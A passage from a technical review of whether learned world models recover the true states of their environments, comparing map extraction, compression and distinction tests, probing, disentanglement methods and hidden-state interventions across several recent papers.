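| Ordinary transformer | 99.00% | 29.53% | 16.82 | – |
| Next colour, one bottleneck | 98.94% | 6.61% | 1.00 | 0.532 |
| Next colour and next code, one bottleneck | 98.74% | 99.20% | 1.00 | 0.118 |
| Next three colours, one bottleneck | 99.06% | 99.55% | 1.00 | 0.124 |
| Next three colours, four bottlenecks | 99.00% | 96.59% | 1.00 | 0.186 |

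Two networks differ by only 0.12 percentage points in how accurately they predict the next observation, but one improves 6.61% of problems and the other improves 99.55%. Prediction accuracy is therefore a very poor indicator of whether the latent codes match the squares.

The failures come from merged states. A network that predicts only the next colour can give the same code to all squares whose neighbours have the same colours. With four colours, there are $4^4 = 256$ combinations of neighbouring colours for 300 squares. If the colours are random, about 69% of squares share their combination with at least one other, so the map has many false shortcuts. Adding bottlenecks does not help. The version with four bottlenecks improved 6.21% of problems, and the shortest routes for these problems averaged only 2.15 moves.

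Predicting three colours removes the ambiguity because the network must then account for every square within three moves. A square far from the walls has 24 such squares around it, and two squares are very unlikely to agree on all of them by chance. Three moves are also enough to distinguish the copies of the repeated 4 by 4 patch, since the agent can leave it from any square in at most two moves. But the central squares of a repeated 8 by 8 patch would be four moves from the outside, so predicting three colours would not require the network to tell their copies apart.

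By contrast, predicting the next code can push the network to separate the two copies, one square at a time from the edges inwards. If the network gives the squares at the edge of the two copies different codes, merging the squares just inside makes the next code impossible to predict, and the loss rises.

The table also shows that a wrong map can be worse than none, since the ordinary transformer improves more problems than the network that predicts one colour. However, the comparison favours the transformer, because the planner with a map submits only one route. The transformer simulates 100 random walks and submits every one that seems to reach the target, and the researchers count the shortest that does.

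Noise in the training data widens the gap between prediction and planning. When Dedieu and colleagues replaced 20% of the training observations with random ones, the network with three-colour training and one bottleneck still predicted 98.30% of test observations and improved 94.18% of problems. With 30% replaced, it predicted 93.92% of test observations and improved 58.20% of problems.

### Good maps from redundant codes

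A map can be nearly perfect even when the bottlenecks are redundant. The codes for the simulated 3D rooms are the most redundant in the experiments, with a disentanglement accuracy of 99.06%, yet their maps are among the best. With three-step prediction and four bottlenecks, the graph distance is 0.017 and the planner improves 99.95% of problems. The networks for in-context learning have a disentanglement accuracy of 94.02%. After training on 10,000 rooms, they also reach a graph distance of 0.017, and the planner improves 97.0% of problems in new rooms.

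These results do not show that redundancy improves maps. The 2D rooms have the lowest disentanglement accuracy of the three experiments and the highest graph distance, but the environments differ in size and in what the agent observes. The program also had only 20 seconds to compute each distance in the in-context experiment. The step that merges similar tuples favours redundant codes, and repeating the extraction without it would show how much the result depends on it.

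Redundant codes can also produce bad maps. In the 3D rooms, networks that have four bottlenecks and predict only the next observation improved 65.30% of problems. In one room that the researchers examined closely, the map merged three pairs of states.

Drawings of the maps warrant some caution as evidence. For the 2D rooms, Dedieu and colleagues place each node at the true position where it is most often active, so the orderly layout comes partly from their placement. The connections between nodes come from the codes. For a room shaped like the surface of a cube, they used a layout algorithm that was given only the graph, and the result still resembled a cube.

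The planning results also concern the map, not the network's own ability to plan, because the network supplies links between neighbouring places and separate software combines them into a route. This division let the researchers add a penalty for squares of a chosen colour without retraining anything, and the planner still improved 99.55% of problems. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that language models also rely mainly on separate links when they reason about relations in a prompt, such as who is whose daughter. Those models combined the links themselves, without separate software, when a question required it, instead of placing everyone in a global coordinate system in advance.

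### A closer map with worse routes

In the rooms with twelve colours, graph distance and planning disagree about which network is best.

| Network | Next-observation accuracy | Problems improved | Graph distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next colour, one bottleneck | 89.46% | 17.31% | 0.265 |
| Next colour, four bottlenecks | 99.75% | 59.37% | 0.033 |
| Next colour and next code, four bottlenecks | 99.71% | 96.58% | 0.157 |
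| Next three colours, four bottlenecks | 99.73% | 99.75% | 0.160 |

Among the networks with four bottlenecks, the one that predicts only the next colour has by far the lowest graph distance and by far the worst routes.

Counting the edits shows how this can happen. With twelve colours there are 20,736 combinations of neighbouring colours, so chance rarely makes two squares look alike. The main exceptions are the inner squares of the repeated patch, where eight squares share four codes. To correct the map, one has to add four nodes, add twelve edges for them and remove eight edges from the merged nodes, which makes 24 edits. The true room has 300 squares and 565 pairs of adjacent squares. If every edit costs 1, and leaving aside the loops where the agent walks into a wall, the normalized distance is at most

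$$\frac{24}{865 + 857} \approx 0.014.$$

The damage that wrong edges do to planning depends on where they lead, but edit distance only counts them. A few false connections between distant regions can end up in a large share of the shortest routes.

Dedieu and colleagues do not explain why three-colour training has the higher distance. Duplicate nodes are one possible cause. Under the same assumptions, about 66 of them with four edges each would produce a distance of 0.160, and every route through them would still be valid. Missing edges are less likely, because the map would have to lack about 240 of its 565 edges, yet the successful routes are on average only 1% longer than the shortest possible. The time limit may also have left some published distances too high.

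Results from the cube-shaped rooms confirm that a large graph distance does not always harm path planning. Networks trained there on the next three observations have a graph distance of 0.304, nearly twice that of the twelve-colour rooms, but the planner still improves 99.05% of problems, with a path-length ratio of 1.03.

Planning is the better test for merged states, provided the start and target points cover the whole room. It is poor at detecting surplus codes because two accurate nodes for the same square can both lead to valid routes, so even a success rate near 100% does not establish a one-to-one match between codes and states.

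### Codes for an uncertain position

The planning problems begin at step 50, so they largely avoid the early codes that represent uncertainty about the agent's position.

A code of this kind is a belief state, a summary of the past that is as good for prediction as the whole past. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, define it formally. If $X_{1:t}$ is the history and $b_t$ a summary computed from it, then $b_t$ is a belief state if

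$$\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}]$$

for every bounded function $f$ of the future. In an aliased room, a perfect network should therefore have codes for sets of possible squares as well as codes for single squares.

Dedieu and colleagues' map does not represent sets of possible positions. Codes for uncertain positions are rare, so the threshold removes most of them, and the last step assigns each removed code to a node with similar transitions. In effect, this turns a code for several possible squares into a code for a single square, which may be the wrong one.

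This produces jumps, which the researchers call teleportation. The agent's estimated position moves between two nodes that are not neighbours, although the agent has taken one ordinary step. Jumps occur at about 5% of steps around the 20th observation, and the rate later settles near 0.75%. It falls below 1% at observation 60 according to the main text, but at observation 100 according to the appendix. In one stretch of ten observations, the estimated position jumped five times while the network predicted every next colour correctly.

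Dedieu and colleagues attribute the jumps to the clustering procedure, not the network. They write that a lower threshold should remove the jumps but would make the map of the room inaccurate. The example of perfect predictions supports their explanation, but the merged states show that accurate predictions alone do not prove the original codes were correct. Comparing the original codes at the moment of a jump with the agent's true position would test the explanation directly. Whatever the result, an impossible move on an extracted map is a reason to check the codes both before and after clustering.

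### Testing compression and distinction

Extracting a map in this way requires discrete codes, which most networks lack. Vafa and colleagues devised tests for compression and distinction errors that need only the continuations a network allows. The tests rest on the Myhill–Nerode theorem about finite automata, which are worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules. For any two states in the smallest automaton that describes a world, some sequence of moves is possible from one and impossible from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference.

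Let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model allows after history $s$, meaning that every move in them has a probability above 1%. For two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$, the model's boundary consists of the shortest continuations that belong to $L(s_1)$ but not to $L(s_2)$. The researchers compare this boundary with the true one and report three scores:

- Compression precision uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. A pair passes if the model's boundary is empty.
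- Distinction precision uses pairs that lead to different states. It is the share of the model's boundary that really separates the two states.
- Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces.

Low distinction scores therefore point to merged states, and low compression to surplus codes that affect predictions.

The main experiment used taxi routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The network receives an origin, a destination and a list of turns, so each state consists of an intersection and a destination. Vafa and colleagues trained separate networks on shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, and random walks.

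| Training routes | Valid next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The percentages for valid turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. The network trained on random walks almost always distinguished different states but failed to treat equal states alike in half the cases. It was also the most robust to detours. When the researchers replaced 75% of its choices with the valid turn it ranked lowest, it still produced a valid route 51% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes produced a valid route only 6% of the time when they replaced 10% of its choices in the same way.

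The compression test is strict. For each pair of histories, the researchers sample 30 continuations after one and check whether they are allowed after the other, and a single disallowed move fails the pair. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, the score would drop to 0.50. The score also depends on the length of the continuations, and the network trained on random walks scored 100% when they were only one move long.

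The same tests showed a large difference between two networks for the board game Othello, where earlier diagnostics had shown little. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on distinction recall. The network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of their choices, the first network completed 5% of games without an illegal move and the second completed 97%.

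Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to language models. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. They write that no model exceeded 40% on compression, although their table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. These models are all several generations old, so the scores are only of historical interest.

### Training for consistent states

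Teoh and colleagues argue that ordinary training does little to make a transformer compress its history, since the model can look up any earlier item. They add a small second network that must predict the transformer's next internal state $h_{t+1}$ from the current state $h_t$ and the next item in the sequence. They report that this compresses representations better than next-item prediction alone. The method resembles Dedieu and colleagues' next-code prediction, except that the states are continuous.

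They prove that if the transformer predicts the next item perfectly and the second network predicts the next state perfectly, then $h_t$ is a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. Intuitively, one can predict an item from $h_t$, use that item to compute $h_{t+1}$, and continue to the end, so $h_t$ must contain all the information needed to predict the rest of the sequence.

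This rules out merging states if the difference between them can affect later observations, but it still allows several codes for the same state. For example, the complete history is also a belief state, even though it represents every walk to a square differently. The theorem guarantees that the summary is sufficient for prediction, but the claim that it is compact rests on the experiments.

### Does a failed test show a faulty map?

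Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the conclusion that the taxi network had no coherent map. They trained decoders to read the current intersection from the internal activity of the large network trained on random walks. In a sample of 146 pairs of histories, 94 failed the compression test, yet the decoders identified the correct shared intersection from both histories in all 146 pairs.

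They attribute the failures to what happens later in the ride. They kept the turns in each history fixed and moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, while both histories still decoded to the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases. Across seven distance ranges, the correlation between compression and the rate of illegal moves was −0.957.

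Longer continuations offer more chances to fail, so some decline would occur even if the network never became less reliable, but the decline is too steep for length alone to explain. If all continuations at a given distance were equally likely to fail, the two scores would imply failure rates of about 0.06% and 5.8%, a roughly hundredfold increase, while a ride has at most 99 moves.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network loses track of its position when it has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, a situation that training almost never covers. In the test that produced the distorted street map, destinations were a median of 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training, and 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. The network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns, and when the pattern for the true intersection weakens, the pattern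 for another can replace it.

These patterns also nearly merge some states. The researchers sorted the intersections by their legal moves into 104 groups, and for 91% of intersections, the pattern was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. If the network confuses two intersections in the same group, its next move is still legal, so a test of single moves would not detect the error.

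Successful decoding rules out the explanation that the network failed because it confused the shared intersection with a different one, since the decoder would then have given the wrong answer. It does not rule out surplus representations, because a decoder can assign two different vectors to the same intersection, just as purity can be perfect when a square has several codes. The score of 0.983 for nearby destinations is better evidence against harmful surplus, since it shows that the network continued both histories in nearly the same way. At longer distances, a small difference between the two vectors might still affect how soon each ride goes wrong.

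The two groups also apply different standards. Vafa and colleagues judge whether a network has recovered a world model by the sequences it allows, so the taxi network fails regardless of where its errors come from. Beckmann and colleagues ask whether the network contains an accurate map and uses it. When comparing codes with states, low compression is a reason to look for surplus codes, but it does not prove that they exist.

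*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) avoids the problem of later errors by comparing internal activity directly. It studies transformers that write out intermediate steps. If $N_p$ is the set of neurons that are active after prompt $p$, the overlap between two prompts is

$$\frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}.$$

The compression score is this overlap for prompts that lead to the same state. The distinction score is 1 minus the overlap for prompts that lead to different states.

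Overlap is easy to compute but depends on how the network divides information among its parts. Applied to code tuples, it would favour redundant codes. If two bottlenecks each encode the whole position, the tuples of different squares share no index, and their distinction score is 1. If one bottleneck encodes the row and the other the column, two squares in the same row share one of three distinct indices, so their distinction score is only 0.67, even though the tuples identify both squares perfectly.

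## Evidence from probing and intervening on trained world models

Beckmann and colleagues' decoders, which predict the taxi's intersection from the network's internal activity, are probes. A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to recover a known quantity from a model's representation. If the probe works on new data, the quantity can be decoded from the representation. Researchers need other evidence to show that a single part of the representation stands for the quantity, or that the model uses that part.

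Even in a small room, one of these claims can be true while another is false. If one bottleneck stores the row number plus the column number and another stores the row number minus the column number, a probe can calculate the row as half their total, but neither bottleneck represents the row on its own. If two bottlenecks each store the agent's square, a probe can read the square from either one, but the layers that predict the next colour may use only one copy.

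To find out whether a part of the latent code stands for a state, researchers have to compare individual parts with individual states, as factor-based scores such as MIG do. Finding out whether the model uses that part requires changing it and checking whether the predictions change to match the new state.

### Reading game states from two world models

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two networks that learn to simulate Atari games, using Pong and Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. IRIS turns each image into 16 codes from a list of 512, and a transformer predicts the codes that follow. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which generates the next image by removing noise, and has no discrete codes. Its layers narrow to a bottleneck and then widen. The true positions and the score came from the game's memory.

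For every layer, Zhang trained a linear probe and a small neural network on 10,000 frames per game and tested both on held-out frames. A probe that always guessed the average would have an $R^2$ of 0, so a negative value means a probe did worse than that. The table gives the Breakout results for each model's best layer.

| Input and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
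| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, neural network | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect results for the paddle and the score don't show what the models learned, because a probe reads both equally well from the pixels. The ball is more informative, because the pixels contain its position in some form but training made it much easier to read. The difference is probably smaller than it looks from the negative numbers, because the probes were overfitting. When Zhang shuffled the labels, the probe scored about −0.5, while a probe that ignored useless inputs would score about 0. This overfitting may also have lowered the results for pixels.

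Zhang concludes that the representations are approximately linear because the neural probe improves little on the linear one at the best layer. This holds for IRIS, where the gap between the two probes is at most 0.06. But in one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position and the neural probe scored 0.91. A researcher using only a linear probe would have concluded that this layer no longer encoded that position.

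The experiment gives less evidence about how the models use history. The part of IRIS that encodes single images already had an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the best layer of the transformer raised this only to 0.85, so most of the result comes from encoding what is on the screen. In Dedieu and colleagues' rooms, by contrast, the network has to infer the state from its history. Probing for the ball's velocity would have tested the use of history more directly, because a single frame does not show velocity. Zhang acknowledges that probes of single frames may miss what the transformer encodes about time.

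### Probes that compute the answer themselves

A probe may succeed by computing a quantity itself rather than finding it in the representation. For example, a representation of the two-by-two room may contain the row and the column but not their exclusive-or. A neural probe can learn to combine the two bits, so the exclusive-or will appear decodable even if the network never computes it. Logistic regression cannot combine them this way, which is one reason to prefer simple probes, but DIAMOND's later layers show the drawback of relying on them.

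Even a linear probe can compute information that the network itself has not computed. If an agent always starts on the same square of an open field, its row is the starting row plus the number of moves up minus the number of moves down. A network that only stored the list of moves would therefore pass a linear test for position without having a map. Running the same probe on the raw history would reveal this, as Zhang's pixel baseline did for the paddle.

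Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, calls a related difficulty the attribution problem. If a language model attached to a video network describes a scene well, the description may come from the language model's own knowledge. Liu instead leaves the video network V-JEPA 2 unchanged and uses vector quantization, without labels, to sort its continuous vectors into eight discrete symbols. The frequencies of the symbols differed significantly between categories of action that contrast in, for example, grasp angle, but the symbols provided only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the category.

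Liu attributes any structure in the symbols entirely to the video network, because the quantizer receives no labels and cannot change the network. This rules out prior knowledge about actions as an explanation, but not differences already present in the pixels, since videos of different actions also differ in background and lighting. Applying the quantizer to pixels or to an untrained network would be a stronger control than Liu's baseline of Gaussian noise. A difference between two categories would also not isolate the grasp angle, and Liu treats the categories only as proxies for physical properties.

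### Why single codes in IRIS are hard to interpret

The information that Zhang decoded from IRIS is not necessarily stored in individual codes. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, examined the codes one at a time in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. For each code that IRIS selected, they used Grad-CAM to mark the image regions that mattered most for it. They then cut out these regions and used an image-recognition network to compare them. If a code stood for water, its cut-outs should all resemble one another.

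A few codes passed this test, including ones for water, grass, stone and the numbers in the player's inventory. But for most codes, the cut-outs were hardly more alike than randomly chosen ones. Eaton and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which doesn't reward the model for giving each object its own code. IRIS has to reconstruct the whole image from all its codes together, and each vector it converts into a code already depends on the entire image.

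Both findings can hold because a probe may combine parts of the code that mean little separately. Suppose a paddle has four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and a model stores the number as two binary digits, $b_1$ and $b_2$. A linear probe recovers the position exactly as $2b_1 + b_2$. But $b_2$ is 1 at positions 1 and 3, so someone who inspected it alone would see images with the paddle in two separate places and call the digit inconsistent, although the pair matches the positions one-to-one.

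The evidence against the codes has weaknesses. Eaton and colleagues had to discard 90% of their heatmaps because every value in them was zero. The network that compared the cut-outs was trained on photographs, so it may have missed similarities between small pieces of a pixelated game. The method also tests for visible objects, so a perfectly consistent code for a less localised condition, such as nightfall, could fail. Their conclusion that vector quantization alone cannot make such models interpretable is broad, given that they tested one model in one game.

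IRIS also differs in that it assigns codes to an image before its transformer processes the history, whereas Dedieu and colleagues' codes summarise the history after the transformer has processed it. Eaton and colleagues' result is a reason to examine such codes individually, but not a basis for predicting what one will find.

### Full information in mixed variables

The sum-and-difference code is a simple case of a general problem that Zheng and colleagues analyse for continuous representations. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. They build on a theorem by Klindt and colleagues about one such method, LeJEPA. The theorem assumes that the world has $d$ independent variables $z$, each with a standard normal distribution, which change according to

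$$z^{+} = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh normal noise. Training brings the representations of successive moments close together, while a constraint gives them the same normal distribution as $z$. At the optimum the representation is

$$h(z) = Qz,$$

where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The solution is linear because linear functions of $z$ are the most predictable from one moment to the next. Their successive values have a correlation of $\rho$, while any component of degree $k$ has a correlation of only $\rho^k$.

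The objective cannot determine which rotation it is, because a cloud of independent standard normal variables looks the same from every direction. With two variables, the network could just as well learn

$$\hat{z}_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat{z}_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A linear probe recovers $z_1$ and $z_2$ perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1. But each learned variable correlates equally with both true ones, so the MCC is only 0.71. If sixteen variables were mixed in equal proportions, the MCC would be 0.25.

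The learned variables in this example are also independent of each other, so neither helps predict the other. A continuous version of disentanglement accuracy would therefore give the best possible score to a representation in which every part is a mixture.

### Separating the variables again

Zheng and colleagues' method, DSReg, undoes the mixing by examining which observed variables each learned variable affects. If one true variable affects only the left half of an image and another only the right half, any mixture of the two affects both halves. DSReg therefore looks for the rotation that leaves the fewest dependencies. At $m$ sample points it estimates a matrix $B_a$ of how the observations respond to small changes in the representation, and then chooses the rotation $R$ that minimises

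$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m} \lVert B_a R^{\top} \rVert_1,$$

where the norm adds up the absolute values of all entries. In the simplest world, with $x_1 = z_1$ and $x_2 = z_2$, this sum is 2 for the true variables and 2.83 for the mixture above.

Besides LeJEPA's assumptions, the guarantee requires two conditions. No two variables may affect exactly the same set of observed variables, a condition Zheng and colleagues call Structural Diversity. The effects must also vary enough from state to state that a fixed mixture cannot cancel them. A world with $x_1 = z_1$ and $x_2 = z_1 + z_2$ violates this second condition. The mixture above then has three dependencies, as many as the true variables, but a slightly lower sum of absolute values (2.83 compared with 3), so DSReg would select it over the true variables.

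Under both conditions, an exact count of dependencies is enough to recover every variable up to order and sign. The sum of absolute values is a practical approximation to that count. In synthetic worlds that met the conditions, LeJEPA kept the full state but mixed its variables. DSReg raised MCC to nearly its maximum at every number of variables tested. When two variables affected the same observations, DSReg recovered the pair as a whole but could not separate them, as the theory predicts. On networks trained from rendered images, DSReg performed as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels.

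DSReg changes how useful single variables are but not what a linear probe can predict. Ridge regression, the linear probe in Zhang's experiments, makes the same predictions before and after a rotation of its inputs, so its predictions cannot show whether a representation is mixed or separated. Zheng and colleagues also tested controllers, image editors and monitors that act through only a few variables, and these worked better after the rotation in all six tests.

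Structural Diversity fails in Dedieu and colleagues' coloured rooms because row and column both affect the same single observation, the colour of the square. Aliasing also violates LeJEPA's premise, because one colour is not enough to recover the position. A ball that can appear anywhere in an image raises a similar difficulty, since both of its coordinates affect every pixel. Summing the brightness of each row and column of pixels before fitting would separate the coordinates. Zheng and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated or rendered benchmarks, not on a physical robot.

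### A guarantee for individual variables and a weaker result

In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) train a small map on the internal representation of a diffusion model, which they leave unchanged. They separate the variables using extra information, such as the time or the commands sent to a robot. Their theorem guarantees recovery of each variable, up to order and an invertible transformation, if the representation preserves the full state, the variables evolve independently of one another given the previous state and the extra information, and their distributions vary sufficiently with that information.

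With one of Sandilya and colleagues' main training methods, $R^2$ was at least 0.998 in three simulated systems (falling bodies, a robot and a two-legged walking robot), but MCC was only 0.69, 0.68 and 0.63, respectively. They interpret this to mean that the learned variables contain nearly complete information about the state but don't correspond one-to-one with the physical variables.

The low MCC could also come from nonlinear transformations of individual variables, without any mixing. The theorem permits a learned variable to be the cube of the true one, and the correlation between a standard normal variable and its cube is 0.77. Using rank correlation instead of linear correlation would remove the effect of any transformation that preserves or reverses order, so a low value would then be better evidence of mixing. The high $R^2$ also comes from nonlinear regression, which can itself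 do more to separate the variables than the linear readout in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

For the falling bodies, Sandilya and colleagues made no errors in recovering the graph of which variables influence which others, even though MCC was 0.69. This does not show that the learned variables were individually correct, because the researchers first aligned the representation with the known physical variables and told every method how many influences each variable has. The result does show that the state could be used for causal analysis once labels had helped to extract it.

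### Information in the wrong part

A model with separate codes for different factors may still store information about one factor in the code meant for another. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, tested for this leakage in FactorWorld, which divides a representation into codes for the scene, the agent and an external object. In MiniGrid, one of their environments, a ball moves around a grid independently of the agent. They combined four agent paths with four ball paths on each map, so they could vary either one while keeping the other the same.

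They compared an early version of the model with a control that had almost the same number of parameters. The early version first computes the scene code, subtracts its contribution from the full representation, and extracts the other two codes from the remainder. The control extracts all three codes directly. They then used linear probes to test whether the states of the agent and the ball could be read from the scene code, which should contain neither.

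| State read from the scene code | Probe error, control | Probe error, early FactorWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.487 | 0.335 |
| Ball | 0.597 | 0.555 |

Always guessing the average would give an error of roughly 1. A lower error means more leakage, so the scene code of the model designed to separate the factors contained more information about the agent than the control's did. Subtracting the scene code keeps its contents out of the remainder but does not stop the scene code from encoding the agent's state.

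These figures do not apply to the final version, which Shi and colleagues trained without the objectives for reconstructing and recombining the codes. They tested that version more carefully, by giving a probe the scene code and the agent's true state and training it to predict the ball's state. Adding the agent code reduced the error by 13.7% for a linear probe and 10.0% for a neural network. Because the probe already had the agent's true state, a correlation between agent and ball could not by itself explain the improvement. Leakage in the other direction was below 2%.

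The same agent code looked well separated by another measure. On average, changing only the ball's path moved the code 0.13 times as far as changing only the agent's path, compared with 0.51 times in the control. However, a code that moves little with the ball can still contain information about it. If the ball shifts the code by a tenth of a unit in a consistent direction, a linear probe can multiply that shift by ten. Testing whether the information is absent therefore requires a probe.

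A model does not necessarily use the information that leaks into the wrong code. Shi and colleagues tested for use by giving their planner ball codes from the wrong episodes. The planner reached its goal in 82.40% of episodes with either the correct or the wrong codes, and in 81.47% when they replaced the ball code with zeros. It apparently did not need the correct code, but it also received the full representation, which still contained information about the ball. Changing one copy of some information cannot show that a model ignores that information when the model has other copies.

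### Changing the hidden state

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, cite Hewitt and Liang's work from 2019 for the point that a model need not use what a probe can decode. Zhang tested use in a middle layer of IRIS's transformer, by shifting its hidden state $h$ along the direction $\hat{w}$ that the linear probe had found:

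$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}.$$

The further Zhang moved the state, the more the predicted codes changed. For each of the three positions in Breakout, the correlation between $|\alpha|$ and the amount of change, measured by the KL divergence between the two predictions, was about 0.97. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses these directions.

The correlation is weak evidence, because shifts in almost any direction would produce it. For small shifts of a smooth model, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, and evenly spaced numbers from 0 upwards also have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares. Zhang does not report shifts in random directions for comparison. The divergence also measures only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place.

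Liu and Chen's own experiment meets a stricter standard. They trained a recurrent network with a hidden state of 192 numbers to predict two discs that move and collide. Their question was whether a single change to the hidden state could make the network continue as if one disc had a different velocity. The training data included both ordinary trajectories and ones with an edited velocity. The procedure had four steps:

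1. Show the network the edited velocity as a normal observation, to confirm that it can predict the altered future.
2. Compare its hidden states with and without the edit in 1,024 cases, and find the few directions that account for most of the difference.
3. Fit a simple linear rule that calculates how far to move along each direction from the discs' current state and the desired edit.
4. Apply this patch once, and let the network predict twelve further steps without new observations.

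They tried 1, 2, 4 and larger numbers of directions. Four was the smallest number that met their criteria in at least two of three networks, though they did not try three directions. They then repeated the procedure unchanged on three newly trained networks. A network passed if at least 80% of cases with collisions and at least 80% of cases without them met all the criteria. Two passed. The third reached 97% in cases with collisions but only 71% in those without.

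Random patches of the same size failed in all three networks, and patches for the wrong disc did not produce the intended future. These controls show that the effect depended on the patch's content, not just its size. The same four directions could also change both velocity components of a disc, although Liu and Chen had fitted them only to edits of one component.

Liu and Chen's attempt to shift a disc's position shows most clearly why the controls matter. Networks with the intended patch, a random patch, and no patch all passed the basic accuracy test every time, so the test could not detect whether the edit had worked. Zhang's interventions have no comparable controls.

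Patching the four directions works, but the network does not keep velocity separate from the rest of its hidden state. In a linear approximation of the network's dynamics, less than 3% of the patch's strength remained in the four directions after one step, and the rest had spread through the hidden state. The patch is sufficient to change the predicted motion, but the network may have other representations of velocity. To show that these directions are necessary, one would have to remove their information and find that the network could no longer predict the motion. The network's world was also simple and fully observed, so an intervention on a code inferred from a long history could turn out differently.

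Dedieu and colleagues' architecture would make such a test straightforward. The code tuple is the only route from the past to the prediction, so replacing one square's tuple with another's should change the predicted colours to those around the new square. With redundant bottlenecks, an experimenter would need to replace all four indices. If only one changed, the other three would still indicate the old square, and an unchanged prediction would not show whether the network normally uses the replaced index.
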